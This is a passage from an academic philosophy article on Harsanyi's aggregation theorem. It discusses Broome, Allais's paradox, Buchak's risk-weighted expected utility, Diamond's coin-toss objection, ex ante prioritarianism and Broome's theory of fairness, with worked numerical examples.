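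Broome explored one defense of personal and general coherence but could not complete it. It matches each betterness relation with the coherent preferences of some rational person. The natural candidate for Ann's betterness relation is someone who cares only about Ann's good, and for general betterness it is someone who cares impartially about everyone's good.

This argument assumes that a rational person can always prefer the better of two prospects. But if betterness violated independence, nobody whose preferences satisfied independence could always prefer the better prospect. So a critic who doubts that betterness is coherent has no reason to grant this assumption.

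McCarthy thinks the detour is unnecessary because most arguments about rational preference, like the one with the biased coin, can be rewritten as arguments about betterness that commit us to less. Similarly, Broome defends the axioms as requirements on rational preference in Chapter 5 of *Weighing Goods*, then extends the defence to betterness in the next chapter.

Much of the argument goes into defending the *sure-thing principle*, a close relative of the independence axiom. Applied to goodness, it means that if two prospects lead to the same outcome in some state of the world, that state makes no difference to which prospect is better. An obvious objection is that some value might depend on several states together, so you would miss it by looking at one state at a time. Suppose a patient enters one of two lotteries decided by a coin toss. Both give her nothing on tails, but on heads one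 gives her a cure and the other a mild painkiller. Getting nothing is surely worse for her if she has just missed a cure, because she will be more disappointed. So how bad tails is seems to depend on what would have happened on heads.

Broome answers by describing the outcomes more fully. Getting nothing and being bitterly disappointed is a different outcome from getting nothing and hardly minding. So the two lotteries have different outcomes on tails, and the sure-thing principle doesn't apply to them. The disappointment counts as part of the outcome in which it occurs.

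If every difference between prospects makes for a different outcome, however, no two prospects ever share an outcome, and no ranking could violate the principle. Broome therefore limits which differences count. For preferences, two outcomes count as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other, and for betterness, only if they differ in a way that could make one better than the other. With that limit, the principle is substantive, because it implies that whatever makes a prospect good or bad lies in its possible outcomes. This is plausible for disappointment, which is a feeling that somebody has, but less obvious for the value of a fair chance or of safety from risk.

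Harsanyi defended his version of the principle of personal good as a form of individualism. He thought moral evaluation should depend on how things go for individuals, not on "the separate interests of a superindividual state or of impersonal cultural values". If a policy is better for some citizens and worse for none, a politician can't object that it is worse for the nation. The principle is more secure for goodness than for preferences. When everybody prefers a prospect because they share a false belief about it, their agreement is a poor reason to think it better. This objection doesn't apply if the prospect really is better for each of them. But applying the principle to goodness requires a single set of probabilities for judging everyone's prospects.

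The principle is also easier to accept for outcomes than for prospects. Hardly anyone denies that an outcome is better if it is better for some people and worse for nobody, although someone who values equality in itself might. But the proof needs the principle to hold for prospects, including the two coin tosses with fruit. The two tosses are equally good for Ann and equally good for Bob, but in the "together" toss they both do well or both do badly, while in the "separately" toss exactly one of them does well. Someone who cares about the pattern of the final outcomes will say this difference matters and the principle ignores it.

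### Why the badness of risk matches the badness of inequality

The theorem also connects how bad it is for one person to face a risk with how bad it is for some people to be better off than others, though the two questions seem unrelated. To see the connection, suppose we can measure wellbeing without relying on expected utility theory. From here on, the numbers are amounts of wellbeing on this measure, not expectational utilities.

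Suppose that risks to wellbeing are bad for people. For example, a person's utility might be the square root of her wellbeing. An even chance of 10 units or none would then give her 5 units on average but be only as good for her as a certain 2.5, since half the square root of 10 is the square root of 2.5.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether two people get (10, 0) or (0, 10). For each person, the toss is exactly as good as a certain 2.5, so by the principle of personal good it is exactly as good overall as (2.5, 2.5). If it doesn't matter which person is better off, (10, 0) and (0, 10) are equally good, and by general coherence the toss is exactly as good as either one. Therefore (10, 0) is exactly as good as (2.5, 2.5).

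So half of the total of 10 units could be given up for the sake of equality without making things worse, the same proportion that each person could give up to avoid the gamble. The square root was only an example. If the gamble had been as good as a certain 4, then by the same steps (10, 0) would have been as good as (4, 4). If it had been as good as a certain 5, then (10, 0) would have been as good as (5, 5), and inequality of wellbeing would not have been bad.

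Broome states the general result in terms of the function from a person's wellbeing to her utility. If the function is concave, so that each extra unit of wellbeing adds less utility than the one before, risk is bad for her. The same function gives her contribution to general good, so its curvature also determines how bad inequality is. If the function is linear, risk and inequality are both neutral. If it curved upwards, for example because utility was the square of wellbeing, a gamble with her wellbeing would be better for her than getting its average for certain, and an unequal distribution would be better than an equal one with the same total.

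Utilitarians and prioritarians, who think that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is, therefore disagree about risk as well as about distribution. Broome, in *General and Personal Good*, connects utilitarianism with risk neutrality and prioritarianism with risk aversion. Harsanyi thought that his theorem supported utilitarianism, because he took utility to measure wellbeing. Broome (2019) presents the same theorem as a powerful argument for prioritarianism, if we assume that equality of wellbeing is valuable. Both accept the formula, in which each person's contribution is independent of how everyone else fares.

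In the coin argument, the gamble was worth a certain 2.5 to each person. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that the premises require this kind of uniformity. If swapping two people's levels of wellbeing never makes an outcome better or worse, then everyone's utility must depend on her wellbeing in the same way, apart from a constant that doesn't affect any comparison. They find it incredible that everyone should have the same attitude to risk. It would be incredible as a claim about people's tastes, since some people enjoy gambling and others hate it. But the claim is about how bad it is for a person to face a risk to her wellbeing, and her wellbeing already includes any thrill or anxiety she feels. It is much less strange that this should be the same for everyone, though ordinary thinking about risk gives us no reason to expect it.

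Broome calls the link between risk and inequality "remarkable and surprising", because the two seem to raise different issues. Nobody can complain of unfairness when you weigh a possible gain for yourself against a possible loss for yourself, but when you weigh one person's gain against another's loss, the loser can. Rawls similarly complained that utilitarianism extends to a whole society a principle that makes sense for one person's choices. A larger gain later compensates a person for a sacrifice now, but one person's gain doesn't compensate somebody else. Harsanyi's theorem makes the complaint harder to press, because the parallel between a society and a single person follows from its premises, none of which says that we should treat a society like a single person.

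Many people want to hold that risk to wellbeing is neutral for a single person but that inequality of wellbeing is bad. The three premises rule out that combination. In 2009 Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve defended something close to it, using an example that most readers find intuitive to argue that we should weigh gains and losses differently within one life and between different people. Broome replies that the objection goes back to Peter Diamond in 1967, and that another example does little to advance the dispute when three plausible premises support the opposite conclusion. Anyone who rejects the parallel between risk and inequality has to say which premise is false. Diamond rejected general coherence, and Wlodek Rabinowicz has recommended giving up the principle of personal good. On Broome's reading, Otsuka and Voorhoeve seem to accept all three premises at different points in their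 paper, which would commit them to the parallel they deny.

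## The view that risk matters in itself

Harsanyi's theorem applies only if the independence axiom is true of what is good for each person. Some philosophers and economists deny that it is, because they think the riskiness of a prospect can make it worse for you, over and above how good or bad its possible outcomes are. Their objection concerns personal good, whereas Diamond's objection to the axiom concerns general good.

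The axiom does allow caution. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak imagines two people who would each rather have $50 than a fair coin toss between $100 and nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would benefit as much from the second $50 as from the first, but he would rather be sure of $50 than risk ending up with nothing. Expected utility theory can represent both choices by giving the first $50 more utility than the second, but this correctly explains only Alice's choice.

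Explaining all caution in Alice's way has strange consequences, as the economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000. Suppose that, however rich you are, a coin toss between losing $100 and gaining $110 is worse for you than no bet. If the only reason is that extra money matters less the more you have, then each time you become $210 richer, an extra dollar is worth at most ten-elevenths of what it was before. That value falls so fast that a coin toss between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum, however large, is also bad for you. But someone who applies the theory to goodness can easily reply that the small bet isn't bad for people and that those who refuse it are mistaken.

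### Allais's two choices

In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that makes trouble for expected utility theory whatever money is worth to you. Picture a draw from an urn of 100 numbered balls, with the prizes in Buchak's dollar version:

| | Ball 1 | Balls 2–11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
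| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

You choose between A and B, and then, separately, between C and D. Most people prefer A to B, taking the certain million over a gamble that might leave them with nothing. They also prefer D to C. When they will probably get nothing anyway, they accept a chance of winning that is one percentage point lower in exchange for a much bigger prize.

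No expectational utility function fits this pattern. We can set the utility of nothing at 0 and of $1 million at 1, and call the utility of $5 million $v$. A has an expected utility of 1 and B has 0.89 + 0.1$v$, so A ranks above B only if $v$ is less than 1.1. C has 0.11 and D has 0.1$v$, so D ranks above C only if $v$ is more than 1.1.

The pattern violates independence. Let L be a gamble with 10 chances in 11 of $5 million and otherwise nothing. A gives an 11% chance of $1 million and an 89% chance of $1 million, and B replaces the 11% chance of $1 million with an 11% chance of L. C and D are the same as A and B, except that the 89% chance of $1 million becomes an 89% chance of nothing. So by independence, A is better than B if and only if $1 million is better than L, and C is better than D under the same condition.

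Allais meant his example as an argument about "the rational man", not as a report of how people behave, as Mongin (2019) shows in *The Allais paradox*. He gave two reasons for choosing A and D, which Baccelli and Mongin (2021) separate in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*. One is that certainty of a large gain is worth having. The other is that the 1% chance of nothing matters much less in D, where it adds to an 89% chance of nothing, than in B, where it is the only chance of nothing. Both reasons can be restated as claims about goodness, namely that a guarantee is good for you and that how bad a chance of disaster is depends on the rest of the gamble. These reasons matter because the popularity of choosing A and D is weak evidence about goodness. Leonard Savage, who built one of the standard versions of expected utility theory, at first made the same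 choices and then decided that he had made an error, as Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*.

### Buchak's risk-weighted theory

Buchak turned Allais's first reason into a formula. Any gamble gives you at least its worst outcome, and it may give you something better. In expected utility theory, each possible improvement counts in proportion to its chance. In Buchak's theory, it counts in proportion to a function $r$ of its chance, where $r(0) = 0$, $r(1) = 1$ and $r$ never falls as the chance rises. List the outcomes from worst to best as $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and let $P_i$ be the chance of getting $x_i$ or something better. The *risk-weighted expected utility* of the gamble is

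$$u(x_1) + r(P_2)\,[u(x_2)-u(x_1)] + \dots + r(P_n)\,[u(x_n)-u(x_{n-1})].$$

If $r(p) = p$, this is ordinary expected utility. If $r(p) = p^2$, a 50:50 gamble on 0 and 10 is worth 0 + 0.5² × 10 = 2.5, half its average. A gamble with a half chance of 1, a quarter chance of 2 and a quarter chance of 4 is worth 1 + 0.5² × 1 + 0.25² × 2 = 1.375, although its average is 2.

Squaring the chances can produce Allais's pattern. Suppose $5 million is twice as good for you as $1 million, so $v$ is 2. A is worth 1, and B is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901. C is worth 0.11² = 0.0121, and D is worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.02. So A is better than B and D is better than C, which holds for any $v$ between 1.21 and 2.99. This happens because raising a chance from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199 to its weight, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds only 0.0021.

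The theory limits how cautious a person can be. A gamble is never worth less than its worst outcome, and if $r$ is always rising, a higher chance of something better always makes a gamble better. A person who looks only at the worst outcome breaks the second rule, because improving any other outcome makes no difference to her. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) shows how to keep most of her caution without this defect, by giving the worst outcome infinite weight and every other outcome a positive, finite weight.

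Buchak's theory is about rational choice, and applying it to goodness raises a new problem. She holds that $r$ describes how a person goes about realizing her aims, that it is neither a belief nor a desire, and that different people may rationally have different functions. But if a gamble is worse for you than its average, we need to know whose $r$ makes it so. If it is your own, then a change in your attitude to risk can change which operation is better for you, even though every possible result of each operation is as good for you as before. If there is one correct $r$ for everyone, we need a way to find out what it is, and the argument about rationality doesn't give us one.

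### Putting regret into the outcome

Broome replies to Allais as he does to the point about disappointment, by describing the outcomes more fully. Ball 1 gives you nothing in both B and D, but in B you have given up a guaranteed million, and you may regret it for years. If "nothing, with bitter regret" is a different outcome from "nothing", ball 1 no longer gives the same outcome in B and D, and someone can rank A above B and D above C without violating independence.

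The reply depends on how bad the regret is. Suppose again that $5 million is twice as good for you as $1 million, and that regret lowers the utility of getting nothing in B from 0 to $-x$. B's expected utility is then 0.89 + 0.2 − 0.01$x$, which is below 1 only if $x$ is more than 9. The regret would have to be more than nine times as bad as the difference between a million dollars and nothing. If $5 million is worth only 1.2 to you, $x$ only has to be more than 1, which is easier to believe of someone who would never forgive herself. If you would feel no regret, Broome has to say that B is better for you than A in both cases, whatever you prefer.

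Without Broome's limit on which differences count, describing outcomes more finely could make any pattern of preferences consistent. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. These preferences are circular. Maurice replies that staying home when he could have gone mountaineering is cowardly, so it is different from staying home when he could have gone to Rome. Treating these as separate outcomes gives four alternatives instead of three, and the circle disappears. If people may always split outcomes like this, even transitivity rules out no pattern of preferences.

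Besides the limit, Broome offers a second remedy, which lets people split outcomes as finely as they like but requires them to be indifferent between any two whose difference gives no reason to prefer one of them. Both remedies imply that some preferences are unreasonable in themselves, which followers of Hume deny. James Dreier tried to avoid that judgment with a test that uses only Maurice's own preferences. Maurice imagines choosing between mountaineering and staying home as it would be if the alternative were Rome. Nobody could actually face that choice, but if Maurice would stay home, Dreier counts his preferences as rational. The issue is less awkward for goodness, because nobody needs to hold that all consistent rankings of outcomes are equally correct, and so a theory of goodness can include a rule that some differences have no value.

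The difficulty for goodness is that the rule has to settle the question in dispute. If winning 10 on a coin toss is a different outcome from being given 10, Buchak's rankings fit expected utility theory after all. With squared chances, we can count 10 won on a fair toss as worth 5, and 0 as worth 0, and the average is her 2.5. Richard Pettigrew has shown that her theory can be rewritten along these lines, and Wolfgang Schwarz recommends keeping the expected-utility rule and putting the constraints on the utility function. But this is hard to accept as a claim about what is good for someone. The winner has 10, and if she feels no lingering anxiety, it is hard to see why she is only as well off as someone who was given 5. Broome's limit would forbid the distinction for this reason. However, a person who thinks that risk matters in itself claims that the *prospect* is worse, not that the winner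 is worse off, and she denies Broome's rule that all the good in a prospect lies in its outcomes.

Baccelli and Mongin raise another objection to the reply, that people who redescribe outcomes usually stop too early. If they count regret after ball 1 in B, they should also count relief, elation and milder disappointments everywhere else, and say how much each counts. When Baccelli and Mongin did this for Allais's case, using economists' formal theories of regret and disappointment, they found that the completed account could either preserve the independence axiom or reproduce Allais's pattern, but not both.

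Describing outcomes in full also causes trouble for Buchak. In her examples, a person can be certain of getting a million dollars. But an outcome that includes everything that matters to its value is a whole life, and a person with a million dollars may still fall ill next year or live to be a hundred. The special weight her theory gives to certainty has little effect when nothing is certain. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, argue that her theory has to apply to such complete outcomes. On one natural way of writing out Allais's gambles at that level, her theory favours taking risks instead of avoiding them.

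### Outcomes that fit only one prospect

Broome's reply also conflicts with the way we build utility scales. We found the utility of a stiff knee by comparing it with a gamble between full recovery and losing the leg, and we could have used any chances in the gamble. Standard versions of expected utility theory rely on this freedom. They include every prospect made by attaching any outcome to any chance or state of the world. This is called the *rectangular field assumption* because every way of filling in the cells of a table like Allais's has to count as a prospect.

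The outcome "nothing, with bitter regret at having thrown away a certain million" makes sense on ball 1 in B. But the assumption requires a prospect in which you get this outcome on all 100 balls, and another in which you get it on 50 balls and simply get nothing on the other 50. In neither case was there a million to throw away. The more of a prospect's history we include in its outcomes, the fewer other prospects can have those outcomes.

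A defender can answer that we can compare impossible prospects in imagination. That is reasonable when the obstacle is only practical. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the example of a coin toss that settles tomorrow's weather, which could not happen but which we can understand. A prospect that includes regret with nothing to regret is harder to compare because its description contradicts itself, and it is doubtful that there is any fact about how good it would be.

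### Bolker-Jeffrey theory

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a version of expected utility theory in the 1960s that avoids artificial gambles. A prospect in their theory is a proposition, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends". It covers all the ways in which it might come true, and each way keeps the probability it actually has. If A and B cannot both be true, the utility of "A or B" is

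$$U(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)\,U(A) + P(B)\,U(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}.$$

Suppose there is a 9% chance that I swim without getting cramp, an outcome with a utility of 10, and a 1% chance that I swim and get cramp, an outcome with a utility of −20. If I swim, the chance of cramp is therefore 10%, so swimming has a utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. This calculation doesn't require anyone to imagine cramp having a different probability.

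Instead of independence, the theory has an *averaging* axiom: if A is better than B, then "A or B" is worse than A and better than B, and if A and B are equally good, "A or B" is as good as each. A further axiom, impartiality, lets us test whether two equally good propositions are equally probable. We join each of them with "or" to a third proposition that is better or worse than they are, and check whether the two results are equally good. The axiom requires the answer to be the same whichever third proposition we use.

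Averaging is much weaker than independence, but Buchak's theory still violates it. If chances are squared, a 50:50 gamble on 0 and 10 is worth 2.5, the same as 2.5 for certain. If a coin toss decides which of the two you get, you have a quarter chance of 0, a half chance of 2.5 and a quarter chance of 10, which is worth 0.75² × 2.5 + 0.25² × 7.5 = 1.875. The toss is therefore worse than either prospect, though the two are equally good. Buchak can say that the toss adds risk, but it is uncomfortable to claim that the toss is less good, since you will have a prospect worth 2.5 whichever way the coin lands.

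Philosophers have mostly criticized Bolker-Jeffrey theory as a guide to choice. Suppose you and your twin must each act nice or nasty. If both are nice, each gets 5, and if both are nasty, each gets 1. If only one is nasty, she gets 7 and the other gets nothing. You think so alike that there is a 90% chance she will do what you do. The theory gives acting nice a utility of 4.5 and acting nasty 1.6, even though acting nasty gets you more whatever she does. Broome grants that the theory gives bad advice here to someone who cares only about her own benefit, but he points out that it would be *better for you* if you acted nice, since you would probably both get 5. The best-known objection to the theory therefore doesn't apply when we use it to rank prospects by goodness.

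Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, raise objections to Jeffrey's theory that still apply when it is used for goodness. The theory requires every proposition in the ranking to have a probability above zero and to be divisible into more specific ones. So it has no outcomes in the sense of complete descriptions, only prospects. Its utilities are also less definite than those of standard expected utility theory, because the same ranking can have representations that differ in more than their zero point and unit, and even in their probabilities.

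This looseness makes Harsanyi's result harder to prove. Broome proved it for preferences within the theory, but he needed two strong assumptions. The first is that for any prospect and any person, there is another prospect that this person ranks equally with it and that everyone else is indifferent about. Most people rank nuclear war near the bottom, so there would have to be something just as bad for one person that nobody else minds. The second is that nobody's utility scale has an upper or lower limit. Together the assumptions imply that people agree about probabilities, and without that agreement overall utility is not the sum of individual utilities. Broome concluded that the usual proofs may succeed only because they include gambles that could not occur, and that we should treat the theorem with caution.

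Broome exempted his own version. To talk about how good an uncertain prospect is for several people, we already need one set of probabilities for all of them. If there is a single correct set, his additive view can do without independence and the rectangular field. It is enough that, for each person, some prospect is good or bad for her and neutral for everyone else.

### Adding people up without independence

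McCarthy and colleagues ask how much of Harsanyi's approach still holds if we assume nothing about how risk bears on a person's good. They start from a single ranking of prospects for individuals, which also covers comparisons between people, and add three axioms.

- *Anteriority.* If each person faces the same prospect in two options, the options are equally good.
- *Reduction to prospects.* If everyone is certain to be as well off as everyone else, options rank overall as they rank for any one person.
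- *Two-stage anonymity.* Swapping people's places in one branch of a gamble makes it neither better nor worse.

Two-stage anonymity, anteriority and reduction to prospects determine the whole general ranking from the ranking of gambles for one person. Suppose Ann has a wellbeing of 10 and Bob has 0. By two-stage anonymity, this is as good as a fair coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10). That toss gives each of them an even chance of 10 or 0, so by anteriority it is as good as a toss in which they both get 10 or both get 0. By reduction to prospects, this second toss ranks the same as a 50:50 gamble between 10 and 0 does for one person. In general, an option is as good as giving everyone an equal chance of being in each person's place.

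If the individual ranking satisfies the expected utility axioms, the result is a sum, as in Harsanyi's theorem. If it follows Buchak's theory with squared chances, (10, 0) is only as good as 2.5 each, and the consequences go beyond an aversion to inequality. For four people, the value of a distribution is a weighted average of their wellbeing, with weights of 7/16 for the worst off, then 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16:

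| Wellbeing of the four people | Value |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 5, 0, 1, 1 | 0.8125 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| 5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.3125 |

The first row is better than the second, but the fourth is better than the third. This is Allais's pattern, with people in place of balls. The choice within each pair does not affect the third and fourth people, yet how well off they are determines which option is better. This is impossible on the additive view. The pattern comes entirely from the way risk affects one person's good, although it looks like a concern for equality.

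The sum comes from the independence axiom. In a companion paper, *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019), McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas keep independence but drop continuity and completeness. For a finite population, general good is still a sum of personal terms, though the terms are no longer ordinary numbers.

Giving up independence also creates a conflict with the principle of personal good. Suppose Ann and Bob both have 2.5 for certain, and we replace Ann's 2.5 with an even chance of 0 or 11, which is worth 2.75 to her when chances are squared. The change is better for Ann and makes no difference to Bob. But the overall value is that of an equal chance of being in either person's place, which is now a quarter chance of 0, a half chance of 2.5 and a quarter chance of 11. That is worth about 1.94, less than the original 2.5, so the change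 makes things worse overall. McCarthy and colleagues prove more generally that, given their axioms, a strong form of the principle of personal good is essentially equivalent to independence. So a person who thinks that risk matters in itself can't change only the theory of what is good for each person and keep the rest of Harsanyi's argument. She must also accept that a prospect can be better for someone, worse for nobody and still worse overall, or reject one of the three axioms.

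## The view that fair chances matter

In a two-page 1967 comment on Harsanyi's paper, the economist Peter Diamond attacked the premise that general betterness is coherent, but not Harsanyi's assumptions about personal good. In a common version of his example, a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally and would benefit equally from it. The doctor can give it to Ann outright or toss a fair coin to decide who gets it.

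| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ann outright | Ann gets the kidney | Ann gets the kidney |
| Toss | Ann gets the kidney | Bob gets the kidney |

Many people think the toss is better than simply giving Ann the kidney, because it gives Bob a chance. But if the two final outcomes are equally good, general coherence implies that the toss is exactly as good as giving her the kidney outright, as it did with the single dose of the drug.

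The conflict also arises when the benefits are unequal. If Ann would benefit very slightly more than Bob, coherence implies that giving her the kidney outright is strictly better, but most people who favour a coin toss in a tie would still toss the coin.

Some of the toss's appeal comes from its side effects. It keeps the doctor's prejudices out of the decision and leaves Bob with less to resent. Everyone can count these effects as part of the outcomes, so Diamond's objection works only if the toss is better even without them.

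His judgement also conflicts with a principle weaker than independence. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, trace the conflict to State Dominance, on which two options are equally good if they lead to equally good outcomes however the uncertainty turns out. Buchak's theory violates independence but satisfies State Dominance, so someone could accept everything she says about risk and still have no reason to toss the coin.

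### Applying priority to expectations

Ex ante views judge how people fare by their prospects, before anyone knows how the uncertainty will turn out. The best-known of them is ex ante prioritarianism, which McCarthy developed after accepting Diamond's objection. It values a prospect $X$ at

$$V(X) = \sum_i f\Big(\sum_s p(s)\,v_i(X,s)\Big),$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability of state $s$ and $v_i(X,s)$ is person $i$'s wellbeing in that state. The function $f$ rises ever more slowly, so a benefit counts for more the lower a person's expectation is.

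Suppose that each patient has a wellbeing of 100 with the kidney and 4 without it, and that $f$ is the square root. Giving the kidney to Ann outright is worth 10 + 2 = 12. The toss gives each patient an expected wellbeing of 52, so it is worth twice the square root of 52, about 14.4. The toss is better than either of its possible outcomes, each of which is worth 12.

Ex ante egalitarians also compare expectations, but they care how one person's expectation relates to another's. Broome (2015), in *Equality versus Priority*, distinguishes prioritarians from egalitarians by the form of their value functions, since only a prioritarian's is a sum with a separate term for each person. One egalitarian formula for two people multiplies their levels of wellbeing. If we apply it to expectations, giving Ann the kidney outright is worth 100 × 4 = 400 and the toss is worth 52 × 52 = 2,704.

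Ex ante prioritarianism also changes the ranking of options for the drug that two patients could split. If the earlier numbers are amounts of wellbeing, tossing a coin for the whole dose is worth about 4.5, splitting it is worth 4, and giving it to one patient outright is worth about 3.2. Harsanyi's premises ranked giving one patient the whole dose above splitting it. An ex ante prioritarian can agree with most people that splitting is better than giving one patient the whole dose, and still accept that the coin toss, which is better for both patients than splitting, is better overall.

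This assumes that a prospect's value for a person equals her expected wellbeing. If risk matters in itself, the toss may lose its advantage. Having two people at 36 is as good as having one at 100 and one at 4, since 6 + 6 = 10 + 2, so the toss is better only if the gamble is worth more than 36 to each patient. Under Buchak's formula with the chances squared, the gamble is worth 4 + 0.25 × 96 = 28, so the toss is worse than giving the kidney to Ann outright. A dislike of risk may therefore conflict with a dislike of unequal chances.

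Bradley and Stefánsson explain the value of the toss differently. They suggest that a half chance of the kidney is worth more than half as much as the kidney, because the chances of many goods have diminishing marginal value. If a half chance is worth 60% as much as the kidney to each patient, two half chances are together worth more than one kidney, even if we simply add up the patients' goods. But a half chance would also be worth more than half as much as the kidney to a patient with no rival for it. Fairness does not arise in her case, so the explanation leaves out what seemed distinctive about the toss.

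### Tossing the coin again

Suppose the coin lands heads. The doctor can now give Ann the kidney or toss again. On the prioritarian formula, giving it to her is worth 12 and another toss is worth 14.4, as before. Another toss is therefore better than honouring the result, and the same will be true after every toss. If the doctor always does what the formula ranks highest, neither patient ever gets the kidney. The economist Peter Hammond used this kind of inconsistency in 1983 to defend expected utility theory for social decisions.

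Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal replied in 1992 that the right decision can depend on the past. Bob has already had his half chance, so the doctor has no reason to give him another. Bradley and Stefánsson defend a reply of this kind. They argue that someone who cares about how chances are distributed can reasonably reject Consequentialism, their name for the principle that a choice should depend only on what could still happen.

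That seems a sensible view of the kidney case, but the formula doesn't imply it. After the coin lands heads, the patients' expectations are 100 and 4, just as they would be if the winner had been given the kidney without a toss. An ex ante prioritarian must either add something to the formula for the chances people had earlier or keep calculating expectations from before the toss.

### A plan that is worse for everyone

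Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, presents a harder case. A coin falls first, and then you choose between an equal and an unequal outcome. With numbers filled in, and the square root again as $f$, the case looks like this:

| | Equal outcome | Unequal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Ann 100, Bob 100 | Ann 140, Bob 64 |
| Tails | Ann 100, Bob 100 | Ann 64, Bob 140 |

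You choose after the coin has landed, so no uncertainty is left. The equal outcome is worth 10 + 10 = 20 and the unequal one about 11.8 + 8 = 19.8, so an ex ante prioritarian will choose equality whichever way the coin falls. Before the toss, however, a plan of always choosing equality gives each person an expected wellbeing of 100, while always choosing inequality gives each of them 102. Applying ex ante prioritarianism at the time of each choice therefore gives everyone a lower expected wellbeing than they could have had.

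Ex post prioritarians, who apply $f$ to people's final wellbeing, choose equality here too. But they already accept that a prospect can be worse even if it gives everyone higher expected wellbeing. The main attraction of the ex ante version was supposed to be that it avoids this.

A defender could point out that the formula ranks the better plan higher before the toss, at about 20.2 against 20. The ranking of prospects never violates the principle of personal good. The trouble comes from acting on the ranking at each step and from the failure of independence. Inequality is worse after heads and worse after tails, yet a plan of choosing it in both cases is better.

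One way out is to deny that the better plan is available, since you know that you won't carry it out when the time comes. Gustafsson answers that the only reason you won't is that you follow the theory, which is what we are assessing. Another way out is to be *resolute*, choosing the plan that is best at the start and sticking to it. After heads, you would give Ann 140 and Bob 64, although you could give each of them 100. You would knowingly favour the person who ends up better off, which the priority view is meant to prevent.

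Gustafsson also asks which moment counts as the start. The first point in a diagram of the case is arbitrary, because we could always extend the diagram further back. Starting from the first choice each agent faces doesn't help, since Ann might make the choice after heads and Bob the choice after tails. Each would choose equality, and together they would produce the worse plan. If we start from the beginning of time, it is doubtful that anyone had a definite expectation of wellbeing, because each of us might never have existed.

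Resoluteness seems right in the kidney case, where it means honouring the toss, but wrong in Gustafsson's case. This is probably because the kidney can't be shared, so equal chances are the closest the doctor can come to treating the patients equally. In Gustafsson's case, equal treatment is still possible after the coin has landed, and having had a chance of 140 does little to compensate Bob for getting 64. This suggests that a fair chance is a substitute for something better, as Broome understands it.

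### Broome's theory of fairness

Broome's theory starts from *claims*. There may be many reasons to give someone a good, such as the benefit to her or to others. A claim is a special kind of reason, a duty that we owe to the person herself. Ann and Bob might have claims to the kidney because they are ill and the hospital has a duty to treat them. According to Broome, fairness requires that people's claims be satisfied in proportion to their strength, so equally strong claims must be satisfied equally.

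Fairness in this sense is only about how people are treated relative to one another. In *Treating Broome Fairly*, Piller stresses that the perfectly fair thing to do with the kidney is to give it to nobody, which critics often miss. The doctor shouldn't do that because there is a separate requirement to satisfy claims. The toss is second best in fairness. It treats the patients equally by giving them equal chances, but leaves one claim unsatisfied.

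Suppose the kidney adds 96 to total personal good, being passed over without a toss harms Bob by 10, and losing a fair toss harms the loser by 4. Withholding the kidney adds nothing, the toss adds 92, and giving it to Ann outright adds 86. Now replace the kidney with a treat that adds only 3. The toss makes things worse by 1 and giving the treat outright makes them worse by 7, so it is better that nobody gets it. Piller gives the example of children who would rather miss a family outing than see a sibling win a lottery over where to go. On Broome's theory, fairness gives them some reason for this preference.

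When claims differ in strength, Broome recommends a weighted lottery. A patient whose claim is twice as strong as her rival's would get two chances in three. Critics have objected that the right weights are almost impossible to calculate. Sharadin (2016) defends Broome against this objection in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*.

Broome can use this theory to answer Diamond. If Ann gets the kidney outright, Bob suffers an unfairness that he wouldn't suffer if he lost a toss. "Ann gets the kidney and Bob had no chance" is therefore a worse outcome than "Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss", and coherence no longer requires the two options in Diamond's table to be equally good. The theory also avoids the problem of endless tossing, because once Bob has had his chance, another toss makes nothing fairer and so is no better than honouring the first.

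### Does the theorem survive?

Harsanyi's theorem survives only if the unfairness is both part of the outcome and bad *for Bob*. If unfairness made the world worse without making anyone's life worse, two options could be equally good for each person but differ in overall goodness, which would make the principle of personal good false. Broome argues in *Weighing Goods* that unfairness is "plainly an individual harm". We owe the duty behind a claim to a particular person, so she is harmed when we satisfy her claim less than in proportion to its strength.

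Broome treats equality the same way. *The value of living longer* argues that if inequality is bad, it is bad because it is unfair to individuals, and so is part of their own wellbeing. This is so even though the badness of inequality seems to belong to society as a whole, because it depends on how people compare. Broome calls this move the *dispersion* of a value, and he accepts that it needs a justification in each case. It would be pointless, for example, to divide the value of biodiversity among people and call each share part of that person's wellbeing, since we would have to know the total value before we could divide it.

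This test also applies to the harm of 10 to Bob. If we chose that number because we had already judged the toss to be better, the theorem hasn't helped us reach that judgement. We need some independent idea of how badly off a person is when others treat her unfairly, which is hardest to form when she feels nothing. Suppose Bob never learns that there was a kidney. Broome must say that Bob's life has still gone worse. He can say this because he uses "better for" in a broad sense, but he couldn't if a person's good consisted only in her experiences.

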